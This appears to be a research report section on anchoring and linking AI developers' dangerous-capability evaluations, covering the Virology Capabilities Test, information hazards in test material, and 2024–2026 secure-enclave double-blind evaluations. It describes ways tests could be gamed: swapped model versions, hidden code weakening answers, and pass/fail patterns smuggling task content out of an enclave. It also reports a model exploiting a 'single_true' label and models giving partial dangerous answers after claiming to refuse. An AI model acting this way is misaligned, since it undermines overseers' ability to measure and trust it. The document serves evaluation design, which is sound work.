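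The most open remedy is to publish everything. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for this using OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. One analysis in the paper covered 1,000 questions that are supposed to test simple deduction, such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. The questions fell into three groups according to which models got them right, and these groups largely matched the correct answers. The answer was always "sheep" in one group, almost always "wolf" in another, and mostly "mouse" or "cat" in the third. The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name.

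Published questions can end up in models' training data. The paper argues that openness also helps developers filter those questions out and helps outsiders investigate suspected leaks. It accepts safeguards such as held-out questions, access for verified researchers and release after a fixed delay. These could work for ordinary benchmarks, but a dangerous task isn't made safe to publish by a delay.

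CAISI could instead publish which tasks each model passed or failed, identifying the tasks by code number and withholding their text. It would also have to withhold the models' written answers, since these can reveal the questions. The results would still help readers judge whether a gap between two models is due to chance. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, GPT-5.5 missed about 9 and V4 Pro about 19, but the published percentages don't show how many of the same questions both missed. If V4 Pro missed all 9 that GPT-5.5 missed, GPT-5.5 did better on 10 questions and worse on none, and chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 500 times. If they missed entirely different questions, GPT-5.5 did better on 19 and worse on 9, and chance would produce one that uneven about once in 11 times.

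With such a table, outsiders could refit CAISI's scale, change the weights, check the imputed score and see whether the result depends on a few tasks. They could not judge whether a task is fair. In the deduction example, pass and fail results alone would have revealed the three groups, but someone had to read the answers to learn what the groups meant. A few outside reviewers would still need access to the tasks.

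A second government could provide some of that review. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes jointly tested another Chinese model. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, as Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). That assessment included ExploitBench, which anyone can inspect, but joint review would add more where the tasks are secret. The US government is keeping more of its testing private. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. NIST has also started a programme that grades models on data it keeps private, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation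 platform* (2026).

### A central test and an embedded block

CAISI's evaluation compares models directly. It doesn't measure how hard OpenAI's own cyber tasks are relative to Anthropic's, because it included neither company's suite. Measuring that requires embedding a block of shared anchor tasks in both suites.

A central test could still link the companies' scales, because their models would be tested both on it and on their own suites. If a central body ran the ten anchors from the opening example and got the same results, it would find the same shift of 0.8 logits between A's and B's scales. The developers would never handle the anchors, so neither could put less effort into them than into its own tasks.

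Both sets of results must describe the same system. But a company tests its model with its own scaffold, perhaps in a version that refuses nothing, while CAISI uses a plain scaffold and a fixed budget. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably for such reasons. Linking results from different setups can make estimates of the suites' difficulty wrong, by 0.4 logits in the earlier example. To avoid this error, the central body would need each company's scaffold as well as its model. For the July evaluation, CAISI obtained versions of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models without system-level safeguards, so refusals were less likely to lower the scores.

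CAISI tested V4 Pro after anyone could download it, whereas developers run their dangerous-capability suites before release and often during training, when they can still delay a model or add safeguards. Including a block of shared anchor tasks in those suites could produce a comparison every time developers ran them, but the developers would then control the runs.

CAISI's scale also covers only part of what a dangerous-capability suite measures. It includes cyber tasks, for which CAISI had fitted a separate scale by July, but no test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI uses its private biology questions to measure whether a model answers a sensitive request and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct.

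## The Virology Capabilities Test and the hazards of sharing dangerous tasks

Several AI developers already use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a restricted test of practical virology, which makes it the closest thing to a shared anchor block in biology. Test-takers read descriptions of laboratory experiments and work out what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built the test with the Center for AI Safety and introduced it in 2025. Tests like this are harder to share than programming or mathematics problems because the knowledge they require could help someone misuse a virus.

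### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio wanted to measure the practical know-how that scientists pass on in conversation and rarely publish. Its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322, including 221 with an image. It also excluded general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

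In SecureBio's preferred format, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Someone who knows a lot can therefore still score low. If errors are independent, a person who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time gets the whole question right only about 23% of the time (0.78⁶).

SecureBio gave virologists questions in their own specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist.

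The virologists worked alone, but the answer key reflects what several experts agreed on. SecureBio suspects that models do well because their training data contains this consensus. In March 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for a study of how well experts do as a group, according to its *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and some of the key's answers to those questions may be wrong.

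### Who uses the test, and how

SecureBio gives the questions free of charge, where export restrictions allow, to organisations with a record of work on biosecurity or AI safety, including developers, universities and government agencies. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", as quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks results.

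OpenAI and Anthropic both reported VCT scores in September 2026, but they use different thresholds to interpret them. OpenAI's is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while Anthropic's is the experts' average, 22.1%. The thresholds are 0.46 logits apart, and a model that scored 25% would count as notable under Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Testers also treat refusals differently. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's tests, or 63.1% if refusals count as successes. SecureBio tested a pre-release version, left out the questions it refused, and got 57.8%. Applying SecureBio's rule to OpenAI's figures gives about 60%. The choice of rule can move the score by up to 7 percentage points, or 0.3 logits. Even under the same rule, the two testers' scores differ by about 2 points.

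The choice of how to score refusals matters far more when a model refuses most of a test. SecureBio also has a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of it and outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest. A model that refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets 7 of the other 10 right scores 7%, 70% or 97%, depending on whether evaluators count refusals as failures, exclude them or count them as successes. None of these figures is a good estimate of the model's ability, since the ten questions it answered may be unusually easy.

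Also, not everyone uses the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only the 107 text questions in a 279-question version of the VCT, and warns against treating them as results for the full test. The original had 322 questions, of which 101 were text, so the newer version isn't simply a shortened copy. SecureBio also reports scores on a "VCT-v2", including 57.7% for Astra.

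### Whether it still separates the leading models

Epoch AI's older analysis, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that the VCT was the only one of three biology benchmarks that models had not largely saturated. The test can still distinguish generations of models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 47% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 56% for Claude Mythos 5, a gap of about 0.4 logits.

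The newest models are much closer together. When Anthropic updated its VCT software to support newer models' reasoning settings, two of them changed places.

| Model | Older software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 58% |

Opus 5 went from leading Mythos 5 by 0.12 logits to trailing it by 0.16. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. Some of the change may be due to chance, although SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5, averaged over at least ten runs, had a margin of only 0.3 percentage points.

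With 322 independent anchors and the earlier illustrative spread of 0.6 logits, the linking error would be 0.03 logits. The change of software shifted the gap between two models by almost ten times as much. Adding questions would therefore do little to improve the VCT as an anchor. Developers would gain more by agreeing on one version of the test, one refusal rule and one set of software.

The leading models score near 58%. They may be about equally capable, or they may all be failing the same questions because the answer keys are wrong or ambiguous, in which case part of the gap between 58% and 100% doesn't reflect missing capability. Total scores can't distinguish these explanations. The test is also no longer informative about the developers' thresholds, since a score of 58% is 1.1 logits above even OpenAI's. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test.

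The VCT works as a rough anchor. Its results suggest that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models of September 2026 were about equally good at solving virology problems, give or take about 0.3 logits. That estimate is too imprecise to detect small differences in difficulty between the two companies' other biology tests, and virology questions may be a poor way to link tests of other biological skills. Developers can also have their own copies of the questions and answers, so the test depends on them to keep both out of training data.

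### What each part of a test could reveal

Test material can be an information hazard, which is true information that creates a risk of harm if it spreads. The parts of a test reveal different information, and different people need each part.

| Material | What it could reveal | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which steps experts find difficult | The model under test |
| Answer key | How to get past those steps | The grader |
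| Grading guide | What a workable answer must include and which errors ruin it | The grader |
| Transcript | Usable advice from the model | Anyone checking for faults or cheating |
| Task-by-task results | Which model helps most with which step | The analyst who calculates the link |

The qualities that make the VCT a good test would make a similar test of weapons work hazardous. SecureBio chose problems that virologists expect people to fail without experienced help, and removed those that a web search could solve. The VCT's methods are standard in beneficial research, but the answer key to a weapons test built this way would be a collection of checked solutions that an attacker couldn't easily find elsewhere.

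For long tasks, the grading guide may be the most sensitive document. Anthropic's long virology tasks, for example, are graded on detailed sub-steps. A guide that lists every sub-step of a dangerous process could resemble instructions.

Transcripts can be hazardous even when the model refuses. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it could not help and then gave a partly correct answer. On one task it said this in every run and still earned marks. When SecureBio quoted one of these refusals, it redacted the dangerous objective and the tools the model had named. A custodian would have to protect refused runs as carefully as successful ones.

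An attacker who has the questions could use task-by-task results to learn which model to ask about which problem, even if the results use only code numbers, as suggested for CAISI's tests. The custodian can divide the work so that few people see everything, because the person who calculates the link needs only the code numbers and the counts of successes, and the grader doesn't need to know which company's model wrote an answer.

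### Why sharing raises the stakes

Each developer that holds the anchors is another place from which they can leak. If each of n holders has an independent probability p of leaking them in a year, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, an illustrative figure, the annual risk is 2% for one holder, 4% for two and 11% for six. Over three years, the risk for six companies holding the same anchors reaches 30%. The true risk depends on how many people at each company can read the tasks and how well the company protects its computers.

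If a dangerous task leaks, the custodian can protect the scale by retiring that anchor, but anyone who has read a dangerous answer still knows it.

Developers already keep dangerous tasks of their own, however, so a shared block that replaced some of them might not add much to the total amount of hazardous material. But six copies of the best tasks could still be riskier than six different collections of mediocre ones.

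SecureBio left some of the most hazardous virology out of the VCT, which lowers the risk but makes the test less realistic. A high score therefore shows skill in related methods rather than the ability to make a weapon. SecureBio's pathogen test comes closer to the dangerous work, so its questions and answers probably need stronger protection.

### Published guidance and the case for openness

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which developers share the VCT, sorts information about biology tests into three levels of access in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). Under these tiers, developers can usually publish their general methods, overall scores, limitations and a harmless or redacted example question. They should share detailed methods and fully specified threat models only with trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers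 and selected researchers. Private sets of test questions belong to the most restricted level, open only to developers, evaluators or national security bodies that need them for a decision.

A secret anchor block would normally fall into that last level. But a footnote allows sharing private test sets through trusted networks, including the Frontier Model Forum, to support safety assessments. The guidance would therefore allow an anchor block, though it doesn't propose one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists briefs up to July 2026 but no later version of these levels.

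OpenAI similarly withholds the three biological and chemical attack scenarios it uses to test its safeguards, citing the forum's guidance, but it showed them to selected outside experts. CAISI, a government body, keeps its biology questions private. SecureBio argues that expert-level AI help with dual-use research needs extra oversight but should remain available to legitimate scientists, and it treats access to the VCT the same way.

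Wider access to the details of a test lets other researchers repeat it, compare methods and find mistakes, and it gives the public more reason to trust the result. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. If the claim is true, the details of the test should reveal less about how to misuse the model, and outsiders have a strong interest in checking the claim. But a question that today's model can't answer may still be hazardous, and another model may be able to answer it.

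The forum also suggests that developers might publish less when a model crosses a danger threshold. This is sensible for a single report, but if developers withheld their anchor results whenever their models did well, the most capable models would be missing from the common scale. Readers might also take a missing result as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold. Developers could avoid both problems by agreeing beforehand to publish the same few figures whatever the outcome.

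### Commercial and legal limits

Anchor results can reveal commercial secrets. A score from an unreleased model shows rivals how good the model is, and a transcript can expose the company's scaffold. Competition law can also restrict what rivals tell each other about future products.

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks, including dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a pilot among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. An anchor block could use the same arrangements, but they don't yet cover xAI or any Chinese developer.

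The agreement lets recipients use shared information to generate training data that fixes known safety gaps. This is useful for most warnings about dangerous behaviour, but training on material based on the anchors could raise or suppress a model's score on them, so participants would also have to explicitly ban using anchors this way.

Companies may also share less if taking part exposes them to penalties. The forum cautions against letting information sharing accidentally trigger a legal duty to report an incident. If a high anchor score created such a duty, a developer would have another reason to withhold its model.

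Neither of the forum's briefs deals with classified tasks. If a government contributed such tasks, it would probably have to restrict them to staff with security clearance and to approved computers. Foreign developers might be unable to take part. Export restrictions already limit who can receive the VCT's questions, even though they are unclassified.

### Harmless substitute tasks

Developers can avoid sharing dangerous material by choosing harmless tasks that need similar skills. OpenAI's September 2026 system card introduced three such tests, all based on unpublished laboratory results that models can't have learned in training. In one, a model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. Another concerns the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria rather than people.

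The AAV capsid test mentioned at the start, in which a model predicts whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus will assemble properly, may be the easiest of these to turn into an anchor. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, created the versions that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but the two developers have made them into different tests. OpenAI gives the model web search and 5,000 examples with measured results, then scores how well it ranks 1,100 others. In its basic version, Anthropic gives the model no examples or internet access and scores how well it distinguishes working shells from failures. The developers could make their results comparable by agreeing to use the same sequences, conditions and score.

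A harmless task is useful only if success on it predicts success on the dangerous one. Results from SecureBio's own tests suggest that this can't be assumed. GPT-6 Astra set a record on the VCT but scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the human pathogen test (65.9% against 66.5%). It scored lower than Sol on World Class Bio, a test of very rare expert knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%). Developers who used the VCT as their only anchor would not see Astra's weaker result on World Class Bio.

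A custodian could run several models on both kinds of task and calculate the correlation, but a wide range of models can make a substitute look better than it is. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability, which affects both tests equally, and a specific skill, which is independent between them and has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. With g as the standard deviation of general ability, the correlation is

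g² / (g² + 0.5²)

Across several generations of models, g might be 2 logits, which gives a correlation of 0.94. Among the newest models it might be only 0.3, which gives a correlation of 0.26. The substitute would track progress over the years well but would do little to show which of today's leading models is more dangerous. The custodian should therefore check the correlation among models of similar general ability.

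Substitutes can also mislead when a developer removes dangerous knowledge from its training data. Its model might do just as well on the harmless tasks but much worse on the dangerous ones, so the link would exaggerate the danger. A custodian could check for this with a few hazardous tasks that no one else holds.

Setting thresholds for substitutes is difficult too. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts about its three new tests and still calls the thresholds preliminary. Harmless tasks can also be faulty. OpenAI retired one in which the model had to identify which of five protein designs worked, without knowing how many did. Some versions of the model inferred that only one worked because a label in the test software included the phrase "single_true".

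### Restricting staff, publishing totals and using a custodian

A developer that receives dangerous anchors can limit access to named employees who run the tests. People who train the model or teach it to refuse should be excluded, because they could adjust its performance on the anchors. This restriction leaves fewer people to spot faulty tasks or work out why the model failed. If the engineers who know the model best can't read its attempts, its score may understate what it can do. These engineers can reduce this problem by preparing the test setup on the developer's own tasks.

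Publishing only total scores protects the task-by-task results but rules out the outside checks suggested for CAISI's evaluation. A custodian could keep the detailed results and publish the link, its error and the effect of leaving out each task, with the tasks identified only by random labels, but readers would have to trust the calculation. Totals can also reveal a model's score on a single task. If a model averages 60% on ten anchors and 63% on the remaining nine after the custodian retires one, anyone can work out that it scored 33% on the retired task (10 × 60 − 9 × 63 = 33).

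A custodian can also run the anchors itself, so that developers' staff don't need copies. SecureBio already does something similar with its own tests, and publishes results for models from nine companies on a dashboard. It tests every model with the same settings, so its scores are better for comparing models than those in the companies' system cards.

This option requires access to models before release. SecureBio had one week with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, while OpenAI's biological content filter was off. It ran automated tests, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours talking to the models. A week may be enough for short questions but not for long agent tasks, and a later version of the model might perform differently. Tests on the developer's own servers would also expose the questions.

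A model can still refuse a task after its filter is turned off. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusal training, avoids most refusals but isn't exactly the same model. On OpenAI's human protein test, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. Anthropic suspects that some scientific weaknesses were more pronounced in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. The custodian should probably test both versions on the most dangerous anchors and report both results.

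### Separate blocks for different dangers

Biology tasks need to stay secret for longer than cyber tasks. Once a software company has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, a task based on it becomes much less dangerous to publish. Developers can also build new tasks from newly disclosed flaws. OpenAI, for example, built an internal version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the cutoff for Astra's training data. Nobody can patch a dangerous biological method, so a custodian might have to keep biology anchors secret indefinitely.

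Separate blocks would let the custodian give each subject its own access rules. A company could take part in cybersecurity without receiving any biology tasks, and a leak from one block would not expose the others. But each subject would need enough anchors of its own. With the earlier spread of 0.6 logits, 40 anchors in a single block give a linking error of 0.09, while four blocks of ten give 0.19 each. However, the single block's greater precision is of little use if the block averages over skills as different as virology and network attacks. Two companies' models could have the same average even if one was much better at biology and the other at hacking.

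## Google DeepMind's 2026 trial of mutually confidential testing

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside organisations had tested one of its models without showing the company their questions. The testers did not see the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone with a copy run it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this as the first such test of a company's private, "frontier class" model. A custodian using the same method could run secret anchor tasks on a developer's model without sending them to the developer in readable form.

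### Why testers need privacy too

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* formally defines a mutual privacy problem as one in which the tester and the developer each need information that the other wants to keep private. With an anchor block, the custodian needs a version of the model without safeguards, which developers rarely hand over, and the developer's servers need the text of the tasks.

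As an example of what testers lose, the paper cites OpenAI's o3, which ran only on OpenAI's servers and so was tested on ARC-AGI's semi-private puzzles instead of the set that nobody outside has seen. Testers may also want to hide how they score answers, because a developer that knows the scoring method can build its model to suit it.

Testers would not have this problem if they could run the model on their own computers, but developers guard their weights closely. In *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the trial, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside tester that has received a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could be kept secret.

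### The two evaluations

The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that Google released in 2025. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations. AVERI, an institute for independent checks of AI systems, ran the first with prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking consortium. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran the second with its own prompts, designed to draw out content that is harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the open-source software through which the parties exchanged and approved material. Google supplied the model and the cloud servers.

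AVERI's prompts came from the reserve of AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They cover subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AILuminate measures whether a model gives harmful answers, not how capable it is, so a model that refused every prompt would do well on AILuminate and badly on an anchor block.

The technical report omits the scores and the number of prompts, so the trial shows only that several organisations could agree on such a test and complete it. It is unknown whether a model scores the same under these conditions as on its usual servers. Google could find out by running a published benchmark both ways.

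### From sealed hardware to graded answers

The model ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. The hardware encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company operating the computer can't read it. The trial used a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. The processor creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

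Before sending anything, each side needs proof, called attestation, of which software the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip then signs the list of hashes with a secret key built in by its manufacturer, which publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. Each side also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed list, so that no one can present an old list as a new one.

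If Google added a line of code that copied every prompt to a log, the hash of that layer would change and AVERI would withhold its prompts. This check works only if AVERI knows what the hash should be. The surest way to find out is to build the software from its public source code and calculate the hash, which requires every build to produce exactly the same file.

The enclave also creates a pair of encryption keys when it starts and puts the public key in the signed report. Each side uses that key to open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, then sends its weights or prompts. Another machine could copy the report, but it could not decrypt the data without the private key.

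Through PySyft, each side uploads its code and reviews the other's, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. They can first exchange mock versions of the model and the test to check that the code works. Either side can black out trade secrets in its code. The software then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out of the enclave.

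The two sides also agree in advance on who receives the output. In the general design, the enclave scores the answers and releases only totals, but in the first evaluation AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers themselves.

| | Google DeepMind | The testers |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Visible | Hidden |
| Code that runs the model | Visible | Partly hidden |
| Prompts | Hidden | Visible |
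| Model's answers | Hidden | Visible |

### Whom the parties still had to trust

An enclave reduces the number of organisations that a tester must trust, but everyone still relies on Intel and NVIDIA to have built the chips correctly and kept the signing keys safe. Some of the chips' lowest-level software is secret, so outsiders can't rebuild it. Researchers have also broken earlier kinds of enclave, for example by inducing faults in the hardware or measuring signals it gives off as it works.

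Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test. This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to conspire to read the data and have little reason to. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The source code of Google's enclave software is open and outside parties have validated the build process, but outsiders could not reproduce individual builds because each includes a private signing key.

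The check against the approved list also could not cover all the code that runs Gemini. That code depends on Google's private software, which would have taken too much engineering to replace entirely with open-source functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Trask and colleagues disclose all these limits, and there is no sign that Google saw any prompts. But the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" in their abstract is too strong for a setup in which the tester had to take some of Google's code on trust.

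A custodian could avoid some of this by renting the enclave from a cloud company that takes no part in the comparison. Google would then have to send its weights to that company's computers and rely on the same hardware protection that it asks testers to accept. Its willingness to do this would be some evidence of how far it trusts the method.

### The 2024 trial with public material

Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined had tried a smaller version in 2024, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own models. The UK institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of its secret tests, so no real secrets were at risk.

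| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (private) |
| Test | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased prompts |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Attestation services | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |

The earlier trial was better arranged in one respect, because neither Anthropic nor the UK institute owned the cloud or ran the attestation services. However, it did not hide the model's internal design from the tester, a protection that a company with a private model would insist on.

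The 2024 participants took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to prepare and approve the test with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that time. The 2026 report likewise describes legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing cost.

If six developers each ran an anchor block on four models a year, at half an hour per test, the tests would take only about 12 hours a year in total. The legal work and the review of each company's code would take far longer, but much of it would not need repeating. The custodian's code would be the same for every developer, so each could review it once and then check only that its hash had not changed.

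### Running agent tasks

Both trials used questions with written answers. Agent tasks are harder to protect because the model uses tools over many steps, and each command can reveal part of the task.

A custodian could put the model in an enclave and keep the simulated network, files and tools on the custodian's own computers, with an encrypted connection between the two, so the developer would see neither the commands nor the replies. But the approved-list check rules out any function that can send data out of the enclave, and an agent's commands have to leave it. The custodian's code would need to control that single connection, and the developer's hidden code would need to have no other way to send data out. The model's search queries would still expose tasks that need the open internet.

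Model size is another obstacle, because the H100 used in the 2026 trial has only 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for the weights alone, which would take at least 13 such chips. The largest models would need groups of enclaves connected by encrypted links. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a group running a private model on a secret test, and the 2024 participants warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model. Both reports cite NVIDIA's published H100 results for a slowdown from encryption of less than 5%, but neither includes a measurement for a large group of chips.

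### Which model is in the enclave

Attestation shows which software the enclave is running, but the weights arrive separately, and Trask and colleagues describe no check that they belong to the model Google offers to the public. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* warns that a developer might swap versions between a test and a release, and suggests identifying each version by an arbitrary code that reveals nothing else about it. That code could be a hash of the weights. Confirming a match would also require running the released model on hardware that reports its hash, or having a trusted inspector check it.

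For linking, it matters more that the same model attempts both the anchors and the developer's own tasks. That model may be a version without safeguards that the developer never releases. In the opening example, B's model averages 1.6 on the anchors and leads A's by 0.8. If B ran an earlier version in the enclave and it averaged 1.2, the lead would shrink to 0.4. B could avoid suspicion by also running its own suite on attested hardware, so that the same hash appeared in both sets of results.

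Hiding the tasks stops a developer from training its model to fail particular anchors, but the developer still knows that whatever runs in the enclave is part of the shared test, and its hidden code could weaken every answer there. The check on hidden code covers only whether it can send data out, not whether it weakens the model's answers. A custodian could mix in harmless public tasks and compare the results with those from the developer's ordinary service. A large shortfall would be suspicious, though code that detected the public tasks could treat them differently.

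*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, would go further by letting testers study a model's internal computations inside protected hardware. A standard interface would supply measurements without revealing the weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information leaves. One aim is to find hidden capabilities that a model's answers alone may not reveal. For now, a custodian would have to rely on cruder comparisons.

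### Failed runs and the approved output

Someone has to read failed runs to find out whether the model or the test was at fault, as the government institutes did in their 2024 pilot. In an enclave test, the custodian can read the transcripts but the developer's engineers can't. PySyft lets the two sides exchange mock versions, so the custodian could write several practice tasks in the same format as the real ones, and the developer could use them to fix its setup before the real run. A developer might also object to showing the custodian the model's full written reasoning, and some faults would then be harder to diagnose.

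The developer still needs some result, and any result could carry hidden information. The developer's code, running inside the enclave, could make the model pass and fail in a pattern that encodes part of a task. If the developer receives only the number of successes in 100 runs on each of ten anchors, each number has 101 possible values and carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. All ten carry at most 67 bits, about as much as eight characters of text. If the developer receives the outcome of each of the 1,000 runs, it could extract 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, which is enough for a useful hint. A full transcript could contain the whole task.

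Releasing only the ten totals would therefore make this kind of smuggling almost pointless, and anyone who tried it would also ruin the model's score.

### The same conditions for every developer

Attestation is a good way to show that several developers took the same test. The custodian can put the scaffold, token limit, tasks and scoring code in one package. Each developer would see the package's hash and could check that its rivals' reports contained the same one. If the custodian changed the software between two tests, as Anthropic did with the Virology Capabilities Test, the hash would change and everyone would know.

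Only the code that runs each model differs between developers, and some of it may be hidden. This code could distort the link by adding instructions to every prompt, or by generating several answers and passing on the best. The custodian could require developers to leave the code for these steps visible, and could limit the computing time for each answer to leave little room for extra attempts.

### Three ways to hold the tasks

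Developers could each hold a copy of the anchor block and run it themselves. A custodian could keep the only copy and test the models through the developers' ordinary servers, or it could use protected hardware. The formula for the risk of a leak gives a rough comparison. Suppose the custodian has a 2% chance of leaking the tasks in a year, and so does any developer that holds a copy. A developer whose servers merely receive the tasks, under a promise not to keep them, might have a 0.5% chance, and one whose model runs in an enclave a 0.1% chance. These figures are only illustrations. With six developers they give:

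| Arrangement | Who could read the tasks | Annual risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Developers hold copies | The custodian and authorised staff at six companies | 13% |
| Ordinary model access | The custodian and anyone who can read the companies' server traffic | 5% |
| Protected hardware | The custodian, unless the protection fails | 3% |

Most of the improvement comes from not handing out copies. Protected hardware reduces the risk further, but never below the custodian's 2%, so it would help little if the custodian had poor security.

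Letting developers hold the tasks still has practical advantages, because they can test a model at any point in training, use their best setup and investigate failures immediately. Under the other two arrangements, developers have to work to the custodian's timetable, and the custodian needs their cooperation. CAISI, for example, tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers, so it can test only what they give it access to. PySyft has a similar limit. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), an outside researcher proposes questions and the model's owner approves them. A developer could therefore block an unwelcome test unless it had promised beforehand to accept the whole anchor block.

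### NIST's central tests

In the summer of 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, began a public experiment with central custody called the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Organisations submit datasets that nobody else can access, each with a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests, applies the same metrics to every model and publishes the results. It protects both the data and the models as "controlled unclassified information", a category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

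In the first three tests, models interpret images from quantum devices (641 trials), genetic variants (10,000) and scenes of public emergencies (3,000), according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. None of these tests concerns dangerous capabilities. NIST's road map, published in July, starts with these tests and results from a single model, and NIST eventually aims for hundreds of tasks and datasets (NIST, 2026).

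The programme's rules would only partly suit an anchor block. NIST is a neutral host with one set of metrics, as a custodian should be, and it plans to publish the uncertainty of each score. But developers take part voluntarily, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, which would be awkward for a company that needs a result before a release. NIST also warns against expecting performance on these tasks to carry over to new ones. An anchor block depends on such carry-over, so its tasks would have to be chosen to match the developers' suites, whereas NIST accepts any suitable dataset it is offered.

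Central custody and protected hardware may eventually be combined. In March 2026 CAISI, part of NIST, agreed with OpenMined to study ways of testing AI when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons for confidentiality, though its example of what to measure is AI's effect on work and productivity. The agreement covers research, is meant to inform voluntary standards, and does not commit any developer to take part.

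A custodian could use different arrangements for different subjects. Short biology questions need to stay secret the longest and resemble what the 2026 trial handled, so they are the best candidates for protected hardware. Long cyber tasks are harder to fit into an enclave, so a custodian could run them through ordinary model access and replace them more often.
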